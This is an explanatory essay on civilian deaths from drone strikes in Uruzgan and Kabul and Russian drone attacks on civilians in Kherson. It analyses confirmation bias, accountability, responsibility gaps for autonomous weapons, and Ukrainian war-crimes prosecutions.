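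Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, who commanded at Kandahar, decided against an immediate strike. He agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

The captain did not know about this plan. To reach him, staff at Kandahar normally had to type a message to the Predator crew, who would radio the controller. The controller would then ask the captain to switch on his satellite phone. The captain thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, but one of the helicopter pilots later estimated about three hours. The captain said he told the staff at Kandahar between 8:20 and 8:30 that he was about to clear the attack, but the log available to McHale's team ended at 6:50. The day officer insisted that he would have stopped the strike if he had heard about it.

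The helicopters received clearance to fire at 8:43. The screeners had thought the vehicles were leaving and were astonished when the first one blew up.

### Findings, punishments and retraining

McHale called the drone crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Associated Press) and found that they had ignored or played down evidence that the vehicles were not an attacking force. He also criticised the command posts for failing to analyse the situation, and found that the captain did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The captain had waited for hours before attacking, but McHale said "the time bought by that patience was wasted" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010).

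According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the investigators also criticised the special operations headquarters for initially refusing to report that civilians had probably died, even though the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene.

General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers over the strike, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. The Los Angeles Times noted that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career. These punishments reached well up the chain of command, although headlines that blamed the drone crew suggest a moral crumple zone. The military disciplined nobody over the Kabul drone strike of August 2021.

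McChrystal asked the Air Force to investigate the Predator crew. In a statement, the US Air Force (2010) acknowledged that "mistakes were made". Its inquiry was less critical of the pilot than McHale had been, concluding that he had acted responsibly by reporting where the vehicles were and leaving the captain to judge whether they were flanking. This is a poor defence, because the captain had to make that judgement without the screener's assessment, which the crew never passed on. Earlier that morning the pilot had also gone beyond reporting positions, repeatedly telling the controller that people were "moving tactically".

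McChrystal ordered changes to pre-deployment training, including harder exercises, case studies and standard terminology. A mobile team was to test command posts in Afghanistan and train their staff to identify combatants. Units involved in the strike had to retrain in reporting civilian casualties, and McChrystal asked the Air Force for guidance on how to use drones.

McHale wanted to ban the phrase "military-age male", which the crew had used for most of the people on the screen, because it implied that every adult man was a combatant. McChrystal agreed, over the objections of senior Special Forces officers, but Gregory cites a 2013 article by the journalist Nick Turse, who found that the term was still in use. In lessons published in 2012, the Army also warned that words like "flanking" can lead people to assume hostile intent.

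### Work divided between continents

Elish has also written about how military drone work is organised. *(Dis)Placed Workers* (Elish, 2018) argued that new technologies tend to hide changes in people's work more than they remove people from it. Elish's earlier article on the Air Force's remote operations concluded that studying how the work is divided helps to explain the "often invisible structures" that sustain a permanent war (quoted in Geographical Imaginations, *Tracking and targeting*).

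The strike strongly supports the point about hidden work. McHale, the general in charge of the investigation, was surprised to learn while questioning the lead screener, who oversaw the analysis, that she was a civilian employed by a contractor, SAIC. The pilot did not know that the ground team had no video, the screeners did not know what the pilot was leaving out, and the captain did not know that a lawyer had advised against a strike.

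Spreading the work also had benefits, because the people who read the situation best were outside the crew. The screeners noticed the children and the turn away from Khod, and Cowan saw no grounds for an attack. The military had arranged for second opinions but had no reliable way to get them to the person deciding. A direct radio link between the lead screener and the controller might have solved this problem.

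Elish's argument explains the conversation inside the control station less well. The pilot, sensor operator and mission coordinator were in the same room and had the same messages, yet they chose to doubt the presence of children more than the presence of rifles.

When many people contribute to a disaster, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The problem was less severe than usual here because the transcript and chat record showed who had said what, at least until the Kandahar log stopped.

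### The same video, different conclusions

"Situational awareness" is both a research term and a selling point for military technology. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman disputes the claim, as summarised by Peace Science Digest, that new technology dissolves the "fog of war" by letting soldiers identify threats more accurately. She examined this thinking in remotely controlled weapons in *Situational Awareness* (2015), and argued in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* that evidence against US claims of precision was mounting. In *Tracking and Targeting* (2017), Suchman, Follis and Weber similarly questioned the idea that tracking technology can pick out legitimate targets.

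In terms of Endsley's three levels of awareness, the crew often perceived events correctly, such as people getting out, praying or driving west, but failed to understand what these meant or predict what would follow. When the sensor operator and pilot saw no rifles, they took this as evidence that the men were hiding them. More video could not correct that kind of reasoning. Geographical Imaginations' *A landscape of interferences* quotes Peter Asaro's point that people with access to the same imagery do not all "see" the same thing.

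Suchman also criticises Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to automate more of this work. Software would count "military-age males" faster than the crew did, but it would retain the dangerous assumption that such males are likely to be combatants.

Some of the mistakes were simpler, though. Benton was wrong about which way the vehicles were going, and a glance at a map would have corrected him. The captain would have been better informed if he had been able to read the lead screener's messages himself. Such information can show whether a truck is getting closer, although it cannot settle who counts as an enemy.

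Gregory begins his explanation with the limits of the video. Infrared showed bodies as hot and cold shapes, and he cites an estimate that even at full zoom the video's visual acuity was close to the US legal definition of blindness. The camera also had a very narrow field of view, and the sensor operator mostly followed the pickup, whose passengers were all male. The women and children rode in the other two vehicles.

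The crew's ability to recognise what they saw also depended on what they already knew. They spent much of the morning debating whether one of the SUVs was a Chevrolet, a Suzuki, a Jeep or a Ford, down to the shape of the grille and windows. Gregory argues that they talked so much about the vehicles because these were more familiar to Americans than Afghan people were. The pilot told McHale that "tactical" movement meant not moving as "normal civilians" would. He never explained what normal movement was, and Gregory asks what the passengers could have done differently to be spared.

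The transcript supports Gregory's account of the crew, but it does not show that distance alone caused their errors. The screeners were just as far away and had a worse picture, yet they were right about the most important things. They also made mistakes, such as reporting no women. The people nearest the vehicles were at least as suspicious as the crew. Afghan soldiers with the captain said nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, and took it as a sign that reinforcements were arriving.

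### Would better training have prevented it?

McChrystal's orders imply that better training and discipline would have prevented the strike. Parts of the record support this. An experienced officer at Kandahar would probably have woken someone, and a disciplined crew would have passed on the screener's assessment even if they disagreed with it. The coordinator said that anyone who picked up a weapon was a combatant, which is legally wrong.

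The crew also said they hoped the people in the vehicles would drown while fording a river, and that they looked forward to chasing anyone who escaped the strike. This is some evidence for Alston's worry about a "PlayStation mentality". But the pilot gave McHale the impression that he felt he was in the situation with the soldiers on the ground. He thought that keeping open the possibility that the vehicles were flanking was "the most conservative call" because it protected those soldiers. This surprised one of McHale's colonels, who took "conservative" to mean not firing. The pilot's main problem seems to have been that he identified with the soldiers and not with the people in the vehicles, which is hard to fix by banning swearing or certain phrases.

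The people behind the decision made mistakes despite their experience. The captain and his controller had each served three tours, and the pilot had flown Predators for more than 1,500 hours. Training had encouraged one of the mistakes. Many Afghans pray at dawn every day, but the lead screener, who was more careful than most, told McHale that the dawn prayer looked "very suspicious" because "we are taught that they do this before an attack".

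Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the strike to criticise the belief that obeying the laws of war is the key to protecting civilians. He argues that this belief is detached from how people in an operation arrive at "compliance". The transcript supports his argument. The controller repeatedly mentioned the rules of engagement, but often as something to satisfy so that the attack could go ahead. At 5:26 he told the aircraft that his team was "trying to work on justification". McHale concluded that the strike fell within those rules but violated the intent of McChrystal's separate directive on limiting force. Stricter obedience to the rules of engagement would not have stopped the strike, though following the directive might have.

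## The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation from Kabul, a US Reaper fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a family home. It killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine of his relatives. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) published their names and ages. Seven of the dead were children, and the youngest was two.

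The military punished nobody for the Kabul strike, although its own investigator found that the people involved had made serious mistakes. It had reprimanded officers after the Uruzgan strike.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, later described the surveillance of Ahmadi at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of planned attacks, which repeatedly mentioned a white Corolla.

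As many as six Reapers watched a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K. Ahmadi stopped there at 8:52 a.m., and a strike cell in Qatar, the team that weighed the intelligence and decided whether to fire, followed him for the next eight hours. McKenzie's account and Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a critique by a former US official, show how the cell misread an ordinary working day:

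| On the video | The strike cell's reading | The innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A white Corolla at the suspect compound | The car in the intelligence reports | The Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan |
| Someone hands over a computer bag | The airport bomber had used one for explosives | It was a laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| The car stops at another compound | Part of a suspicious route | It was the aid group's office |
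| Men load containers into the boot | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| The car parks 3 km from the airport | The closest it had come to the target | Ahmadi lived there |
| A man walks up to the car | A co-conspirator | He was Ahmadi's cousin |

Ahmadi backed the car into the courtyard at 4:51 p.m., and the missile hit two minutes later. McKenzie said the cell fired then because it thought hitting a stationary car would reduce the danger to civilians. The cell had also set the missile to explode inside the car.

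Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. In an example with invented numbers, the odds that a particular white Corolla belonged to the attackers start at 1 to 1,000, and the cell sees three clues, each twice as likely to appear if the driver was a bomber as if he was not. The odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1,000, still under 1%. If confirmation bias leads the cell to treat each clue as ten times as likely, the odds become even. The multiplication also assumes that the clues are independent, but in Kabul they were not, because the water containers looked like explosives mainly to people who already suspected the driver.

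### "Righteous"

US Central Command announced on the day of the strike that it had hit its target. Its spokesman said there were no indications of civilian casualties and that "significant secondary explosions" showed the car had carried explosives. About six hours after the strike, the command acknowledged that civilians might have died. But on 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called the strike "righteous" and said it had killed an ISIS facilitator.

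Some Central Command staff already had reason to think the strike had killed civilians. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* describes 66 partly redacted pages that the New York Times obtained through a freedom of information request. Six of nine witnesses said they had learned soon after the strike that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed three children were dead. The pages came from Central Command, so they do not prove that Milley had seen those assessments when he spoke.

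Milley's reasoning about the explosions was another case of confirmation bias. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why no one was punished for fatally flawed US airstrike*, he said the secondary explosions made it reasonable to conclude that the car contained explosives. Civilian experts told the New York Times and the Washington Post that the scene showed only one significant blast. Nearby trees still had leaves, and surrounding structures were intact. The military later concluded that the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car.

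The New York Times published its reconstruction of Ahmadi's day on 10 September, using security camera footage from his workplace. The next day, Michigan Public (2021) reported that a senior official had told NPR that Central Command still considered the target legitimate. The official was unsure only whether the driver had joined the plot willingly. On 17 September, McKenzie admitted that the strike was "a tragic mistake", apologised and said he was "fully responsible".

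Micah Zenko, a political scientist who studies drone strikes, told The Intercept that the military had changed its story only because outsiders had investigated the strike more thoroughly than it had (*No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*). McKenzie had opened an inquiry within 24 hours of the strike, so the military might have reached the truth by itself, though probably more slowly. Kabul was also full of journalists, unlike most places where the United States has carried out drone strikes.

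### The inspector general's findings

Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, then ordered an independent review by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general. Over 45 days, Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had been directly involved in the strike. The full report is classified, but the Department of Defense held a press briefing and released a short fact sheet, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021).

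Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He thought the intelligence about a plot was probably sound, but that the military had wrongly connected it to this house and this car. The military should have followed a different Corolla, which it never tracked.

McKenzie had insisted that ISIS-K did use the first compound, and said that rockets were fired from it the next day. Just Security cites later New York Times reporting that the military still did not know the location of the building in the intelligence reports. If so, the strike cell began with the wrong address and could not have corrected the error by watching eight hours of good video.

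The communication problem resembled the one in Uruzgan. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the support teams operating the surveillance aircraft could add context only through a secure chat. CNN and the New York Times reported that CIA analysts had seen signs of children at the house, but that their warning did not reach the strike cell in time.

Said's investigators found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but the strike cell missed the child. Said defended the cell, telling reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for one (Stars and Stripes (2021)). He later told the New York Times that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before launch.

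This is a fair defence of a tired analyst who was watching the car, but not of the procedure. American air strikes had been killing children for two decades, and Just Security asks why no one in the cell was trained and assigned to look for them. The target was parked, so anyone who had seen a child would have had time to speak up.

### An honest mistake?

Said called the strike "an honest mistake" because he found that everyone he interviewed had genuinely believed the car was a threat. They could explain their decisions, and he considered their conclusions reasonable given what they knew. He noted that they were following several suspected plots at once, three days after a massacre, with no troops outside the airport to check what the cameras showed, whereas his own team had weeks to study the footage. He also pointed out that if the threat had been real and the cell had not fired, he might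 have been investigating that instead.

That last point is serious, because a rule that punishes only mistaken strikes would discourage crews from striking even when holding back gets people killed. The argument from time pressure is weaker. McKenzie had told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike", since the cell had followed the car for eight hours. That was too little time to learn the driver's habits, but it should have been enough to find out that he worked at an American aid group's office.

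Human Rights Watch replied that the press investigations gave "compelling evidence" that the strike team had not taken all feasible steps to limit harm to civilians. It added that the published information did not justify clearing the staff of criminal recklessness or negligence. CIVIC focused on the military as an institution, saying that investigators had found the same faults in US strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Somalia for twenty years and that the military had not fixed them. It asked the Pentagon to release the report on the Kabul strike, since it had released earlier reports on strikes that hit a hospital in Kunduz and a neighbourhood in Mosul.

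CIVIC's reply is harder for Said to answer, because although a first mistake of this kind might surprise a careful organisation, by 2021 the military had plenty of warning that analysts tend to see what they expect.

Said left the question of discipline to commanders, who could retrain people, withdraw their qualifications or fire them. Austin gave it to McKenzie and to General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command. *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021) reports that neither general recommended any discipline and that Austin accepted this in December. McKenzie was a bad choice to make this judgement, even if it was sound, because in September he had called himself fully responsible for the strike.

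### Error, negligence, recklessness and war crime

The dispute is partly about which of four categories the strike belongs in. The categories differ mainly in what the person involved knew and how much care they took.

| Category | Meaning | What it would have meant at Kabul |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error | Being wrong despite taking reasonable care | A competent team could have reached the same conclusion |
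| Negligence | Failing to take the care that a reasonable person in that job would take | Someone should have checked the building or looked for children, and did not |
| Recklessness | Knowing of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway | Someone suspected that children were there and fired regardless |
| War crime | A serious violation of the law of war, committed with the required state of mind | Someone deliberately attacked people they knew were civilians |

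Legal systems differ on how much fault a crime requires. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, but the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. US military law includes an offence of negligent homicide, which requires less than recklessness. A country can also break the law of war even if none of its soldiers committed a war crime, for example when its forces fail to take feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's main complaint is of this kind.

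An honest belief that Ahmadi was a bomber rules out a deliberate attack on civilians, and nothing in the public evidence suggests that the cell was lying about its belief. The cell could still have been negligent, just as a driver who honestly believes the road is clear is negligent if they didn't look. Said addressed this, saying that whenever he asked people why they had made a decision, they gave him a logical answer. Whether their reasons were good enough depends on details that remain classified, such as who was responsible for identifying the buildings.

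For the same reason, Human Rights Watch could not show that any particular person was negligent. The finding that nobody committed a war crime is therefore much better supported than the finding that nobody was negligent.

Discipline does not require a crime in any case, as the reprimands after Uruzgan showed.

### Many hands

Said told reporters he had found an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved" (Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*). His description is close to a definition of the problem of many hands, a phrase the political theorist Dennis Thompson brought into the study of government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

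Assigning blame for the strike can be difficult for practical or moral reasons. The practical difficulty is that somebody deserves blame but outsiders cannot work out who. The moral difficulty arises when investigators know exactly what everyone did, but no single contribution seems bad enough to match the result. One analyst linked a house to a plot, another noticed a bag, a third saw containers, and someone in another building typed a warning too late. Together these mistakes led to ten deaths, though each on its own might deserve only a talk with a supervisor.

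Secrecy makes the practical version worse. Said presumably knows who did what at Kabul, but Ahmadi's surviving relatives do not.

Thompson argued for judging each official by what they contributed and what they could have known or changed. Thompson rejected putting all the responsibility on the person at the top, as McKenzie did when he took full responsibility for the Kabul strike and faced no penalty. Thompson also rejected blaming the whole organisation, which holds no individual responsible. At Kabul, Thompson's approach would shift attention from the people watching the video towards those who had the authority, and years of opportunity, to put a sceptic in the strike cell or a list of aid offices on its maps.

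### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a different argument about machines in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He started from the principle that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires being able to predict roughly what it will do. The makers and users of an ordinary machine can do this, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways they could not have predicted. Matthias concluded that they cannot fairly be blamed for that behaviour, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what the machines do.

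Robert Sparrow applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considered three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such choices, and its autonomy means that they did not make this one.
- The commander sent the weapon into battle but could not control what it chose. Blaming the commander would be unfair if the choice really was the machine's.
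- The machine itself made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense.

Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for wrongful deaths. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical because nobody can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths they cause.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied by comparing weapons with engineered products such as bridges. Someone decides how often the product may fail, engineers build it to that standard, and users are supposed to stay within its limits. The people who set the standard are to blame if it is too lax, and the engineers are to blame if the weapon falls short of a good one. If everyone has done their job and a rare failure still kills someone, there may be nobody to blame, but people already accept this with bridges. Sparrow could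 answer that the comparison fails because a bridge does not select the person it kills.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), Sven Nyholm argued that robots such as self-driving cars pursue goals people have given them, under people's supervision. He thought it better to see them as junior partners than as machines acting alone, with their human supervisors remaining responsible. This view works well when a supervisor can watch and intervene, but less well for a drone that has lost its link, even though someone still decided to launch it.

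Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate about responsibility gaps had treated several separate problems as one. These include who is to blame, whether anyone can explain a decision to the people it affects, whether officials answer to the public, and whether engineers and users take their duties seriously beforehand. A gap can occur in one of these areas without the others, and its causes may be organisational as well as technical.

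### Is autonomy needed?

People picked the car in Kabul, interpreted the video, approved the attack and fired. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a machine chose the target. No one lost their job or was even reprimanded, so accountability can fail in practice even when the weapon is not autonomous.

The Kabul case is consistent with the arguments of Matthias and Sparrow, who claimed that autonomy can create a responsibility gap but didn't claim it was the only cause. They also meant a stronger kind of gap, in which no person could fairly be held responsible. At Kabul, some people had the knowledge and power to prevent the strike, and the Pentagon decided not to discipline them, though Austin could have decided otherwise.

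If Said was right that everybody acted reasonably, though, the case is close to Sparrow's, because human decisions killed ten people and nobody was blameworthy. Sparrow's principle would then count against ordinary drone strikes too, which makes it harder to use against autonomous weapons in particular. One possible reply, which Thompson's approach suggests, is that the people who ran a targeting system with known faults are to blame. But the same reply is available for an autonomous weapon, because people approved and deployed it.

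The remaining difference is that the strike cell's members could give Said their reasons, even if the public never saw them. Software that had matched a car to a threat might leave a precise record of its calculations but no explanation an investigator could question. Its designers, testers and buyers would also join an already long list of contributors. Autonomy would probably worsen the problem of many hands well before any machine was independent enough for Sparrow's argument to apply.

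### The three recommendations

Said recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how strike cells check for civilians. To counter confirmation bias, he wanted each cell to include a red team, people whose job was to question its conclusions. This was the most useful of the three recommendations, because a red team could have asked at 11 a.m. who worked in the building where the car had stopped.

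Said limited the recommendations to urgent self-defence strikes in towns, which left out most of the drone programme. Zenko objected that the military had received similar advice after earlier strikes, and that the advice did not address the faulty intelligence behind most of them. Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have stopped the attack.

The Pentagon went further in August 2022 with its *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which covered all military operations. Austin had ordered the plan that January after a series of press investigations into US air strikes. It called for a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commanders, and for specialists in the combat commands. It also called for better information about where civilians live and work, steps against misidentification and confirmation bias,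 consistent investigations, and better ways of responding to survivors. In December 2022 Congress wrote the centre into law, and a year later the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

The same month the plan came out, the Defense Department's inspector general finished another study of the strike, *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022), which is also classified. Help for the survivors was slow. By that August, only 11 of the 144 people the government had promised to help had reached the United States, and 32 were still in Afghanistan, according to a lawyer for the family quoted by the Washington Examiner.

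The plan lost support after the change of government in 2025. That March, newspapers reported that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth was moving to close both the centre and the policy office that oversaw the plan. The law made it difficult to abolish the centre outright, but it could not make commanders listen to the centre. In September Hegseth told an audience of generals and admirals that the military would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement". By the start of 2026 the people in charge of carrying out the plan did not back it, and whether a strike cell had a sceptic in the room probably depended on its commander.

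## Prosecuting drone operators for attacks on civilians in Kherson

UN investigators found that Russian drone operators in Kherson, a city in southern Ukraine, could see that the people on their screens were civilians and attacked them on purpose. That is a war crime, and Ukraine has begun to prosecute individual operators for it. The strike cell in Kabul, by contrast, believed that it was attacking a bomber, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

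Russian forces captured Kherson early in the 2022 invasion and withdrew across the Dnipro River that November. The river has separated the two armies there since, and Russian operators on the left bank fly small drones over the Ukrainian-held right bank.

### The UN Commission's paper of May 2025

The UN Human Rights Council set up the three-member Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine in March 2022 to investigate violations in the war. The Commission's paper on Kherson, *They are hunting us* (2025), covers attacks since July 2024. The Commission interviewed 91 people, including victims, witnesses, local officials and medical staff. It examined over 300 publicly available videos, worked out the exact location of 124, and read over 600 Telegram posts. It also collected death certificates and medical reports.

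The Commission took its casualty figures from Ukraine's Prosecutor General, who counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in two districts of Kherson province between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. These are one side's figures, and the Commission did not make its own count. Its interviews and the Russian videos are good evidence that the attacks were frequent, but they cannot confirm the exact totals.

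The Commission found that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians. It found that publishing videos of people's deaths and injuries was also a war crime, that of outrages upon personal dignity. It concluded that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror, which the law of war forbids.

The Commission's most serious finding was murder as a crime against humanity. Killings meet this definition only if they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or organisation. The Commission considered the attacks widespread because it had documented them in Kherson city and 16 other places, along more than 100 km of river. It considered them systematic because operators had used the same methods for over ten months. It had no written order to show that there was a policy, so it inferred the policy from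 the planning and equipment the attacks required, the months of public videos, and the lack of any sign that Russian authorities had tried to stop the attacks.

The Commission's standard of proof for these findings is "reasonable grounds to believe", as Euromaidan Press' *UN traces Kherson's "human safari" up the chain of command* (2025) explains alongside an interview with the Commission's chair, Erik Møse. To convict anyone, a criminal court must apply a higher standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a particular crime.

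### How the videos showed intent

Operators aim these drones through a live camera, so a recording of the feed shows roughly what they could see when they attacked. The Commission's reasoning from the videos went roughly as follows:

1. The footage came from the attacking drones. Its content could not have come from anywhere else, and many videos had on-screen flight data matching drones made by DJI, a Chinese company whose commercial models both armies have converted to drop explosives.
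2. The attacks really happened. The Commission matched videos to places and interviewed people who appeared in them. One man from Kherson said that he had hidden under a tree in January 2025, and that the drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive just as he jumped aside. A Telegram channel had posted the video.
3. The operators had a clear view. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the targets were visibly civilian, such as people on bicycles or in ambulances.
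4. There was no other likely target. The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the times and places of the attacks it investigated.
5. The operators selected these people. Drones followed them, sometimes over long distances, and some operators waited for a car's passengers to open the doors before dropping an explosive.
6. The posts that accompanied the videos described the attacks as intentional. One Telegram post warned that in the "red zone", an area that included much of the city, "any movement is a target".

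The fifth step is especially important because a video shows what was visible but not what the operator believed. The Predator crew in Uruzgan also watched civilians for hours, but their recorded conversation shows they thought they were watching fighters. It is much harder for an operator who chases a cyclist in daylight to claim the same mistake. Under the law of war, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat them as one, so doubt would not excuse the attack either.

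The posts are weaker evidence against an individual operator. The Commission thought the channels belonged to the military units or people close to them, so the person who wrote a threat may not have flown the drone. Whoever ran the channels also chose which videos to publish, so the videos cannot show how common such attacks were among all Russian drone flights.

The channels edited the footage to look like video games and often added music. A senior doctor in Kherson told the Commission that Russian soldiers were behaving as if on safari. This is stronger evidence of a "PlayStation mentality" than anything in the studies of Reaper crews, although the editing was meant for an audience and may not reflect how every operator felt.

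Footage can be used as evidence against either side. Ukrainian units upload videos of their strikes to earn points, and investigators could examine those videos too.

### The wider findings of October 2025

In its next report, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) described similar attacks along more than 300 km of the river, in Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv provinces. It had interviewed 226 people and geolocated 247 of more than 500 videos. These totals also cover a separate investigation into deportations and may overlap with those in the May paper. Local authorities in the three provinces reported that the attacks had killed over 200 civilians and injured over 2,000 since July 2024.

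The May paper focused on attacks on people and vehicles, while the new report looked more closely at attacks on houses, aid distribution points, electrical substations and fire engines. Often one drone made a hole in a roof, a second dropped an explosive through it to start a fire, and others hovered nearby to stop anyone putting it out. A woman from Dobra Nadiia, a village in Dnipropetrovsk province, said that a drone flew through her window in July 2025 and set the house on fire, and that another drove back the people trying to save it.

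In May the Commission said the attacks might amount to the crime against humanity of forcible transfer, because they were driving people out of the area. In October it concluded that the attacks did amount to forcible transfer.

It also identified individual operators, their units and some of their commanders. The units belonged to Russia's "Dnepr" Group of Forces under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky, who reports to the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov. In July 2025 Teplinsky told Russia's defence minister about a control system that let the group use its drones "according to a unified plan".

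Euromaidan Press traced this chain of command up to Vladimir Putin. The chain shows who had the authority to stop the attacks, but it does not prove that everyone in it ordered or knew about them.

During the UN General Assembly's 81st session, Møse said that civilian casualties from drones near the front had risen and that Russian media and public forums were still publishing videos of deliberate attacks, according to *UN*, an article for the Ukrainian news site Babel (Pitsuriak and Kovalenko, 2026).

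### Who is responsible, from the operator to the general

Under the Rome Statute, several people can be guilty of the same attack for different reasons, and convicting one does not clear the others:

| Person | Basis of liability | What prosecutors must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone operator | Committing the crime | The operator intended to attack people they knew were civilians; nobody has to be hurt |
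| Navigator or spotter | Taking part or assisting | They knowingly contributed to an attack on civilians |
| Person giving orders | Ordering the crime | They ordered it, and someone carried it out or attempted it |
| Commander | Command responsibility | They had effective control of the unit, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them |

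Under command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a crime he neither ordered nor wanted. Public drone videos are useful evidence because a commander whose units appear in them would struggle to argue that he could not have known about the attacks. The most active Telegram channel had 50,000 subscribers, was registered with Russia's communications regulator, and posted videos of attacks almost every day for months.

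Prosecutors still have to prove that the commander controlled the unit at the time. According to the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), Oleh Makarevych commanded the Dnepr group until autumn 2023, so he had left before the drone campaign the Commission documented. Ukraine's case against him and four other senior officers concerns shelling.

Prosecutors must also show that the commander could have done more. In 2018 the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, on appeal. The appeal judges thought the trial judges had not properly considered how difficult it was for him to investigate his troops in another country. This argument would be weaker for generals with headquarters near their drone units.

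Supplying equipment is harder to prosecute. The Commission reported that Volodymyr Saldo, the Russian-appointed governor of occupied Kherson, had given drones to military units. Giving an army drones is not a war crime in itself, so prosecutors would have to prove that he meant to help it attack civilians.

An operator who followed orders can use them as a defence only if three things are true:

- The operator had a legal duty to obey.
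- The operator did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not obviously unlawful.

An order to kill a cyclist going to work fails the third condition. The Rome Statute also treats every order to commit a crime against humanity as obviously unlawful. A defendant might have a better case if he had been told that a van was carrying ammunition and nothing on the screen suggested otherwise. He might not even need the defence, because he would not have meant to attack civilians. A live camera makes it harder for operators to rely on an order as a defence, because they can compare what they have been told with what they see.

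Without this limit, soldiers could blame their officers, and the officers could deny giving the order. Ukrainian courts have convicted people at both ends of the chain:

- A court sentenced a Russian soldier, Dmitry Kurashov, to life for killing a prisoner of war. Police said that his commanders had ordered the killing, according to The Annapurna Express' *Russian soldier sentenced to life in jail in unprecedented Ukrainian trial*, which relays a BBC report.
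- Another court gave a Russian artillery officer, Dmytro Zharkikh, a life sentence in absentia over the shelling of central Kherson in December 2022, which killed 13 people. Prosecutors said that he had organised the attack on orders from above (UNN's *Ordered a Grad strike on the center of Kherson*).

### The first conviction of a drone operator in the region

Drone footage can show what an operator did without identifying them. Oleksii Butenko, head of the war crimes department at the Kherson regional prosecutor's office, told the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR), in *Ukraine*, that operators may be 5 to 15 km from the place they hit. By the region's first conviction of a drone operator, in June 2025, the authorities had registered 3,339 criminal proceedings over drone attacks there.

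The convicted man was Stepan Suminin, a 22-year-old corporal in a Russian military intelligence brigade. In May 2023 a drone dropped a grenade near a married couple in the village of Odradokamianka. They had hidden in roadside bushes, and the husband was injured when he stepped out to check whether the drone had gone. The husband told investigators that they were both in civilian clothes and that no soldiers were nearby.

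Prosecutors presented the couple's testimony, along with grenade fragments from the scene and from the man's body. They connected Suminin to the attack through his messages. On the day of the attack, he had sent his brother a photo of a modified drone carrying two munitions and described dropping one on people. He also sent a link to a local official's post about someone wounded in Odradokamianka. When his brother asked whether he had hit civilians, Suminin said it did not matter to him and that "any male person is a target".

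The court sentenced the operator in absentia to 12 years in prison. His messages revealed his identity and his attitude to the victims, which is stronger evidence than prosecutors are likely to find in most cases. He said that "colleagues" had guided him to the target, but their guidance did not make the attack lawful.

### The case against ten Russian servicemen

In September 2026 Ukrainian prosecutors sent a much larger case to court, accusing ten men from Russia's 404th Motor Rifle Regiment of launching attacks from the left bank against civilians during 2025. The accused include drone operators, navigators and group leaders, according to LB.ua's *СБУ завершила розслідування щодо 10 російських військових які "полювали" дронами на цивільних* (2026).

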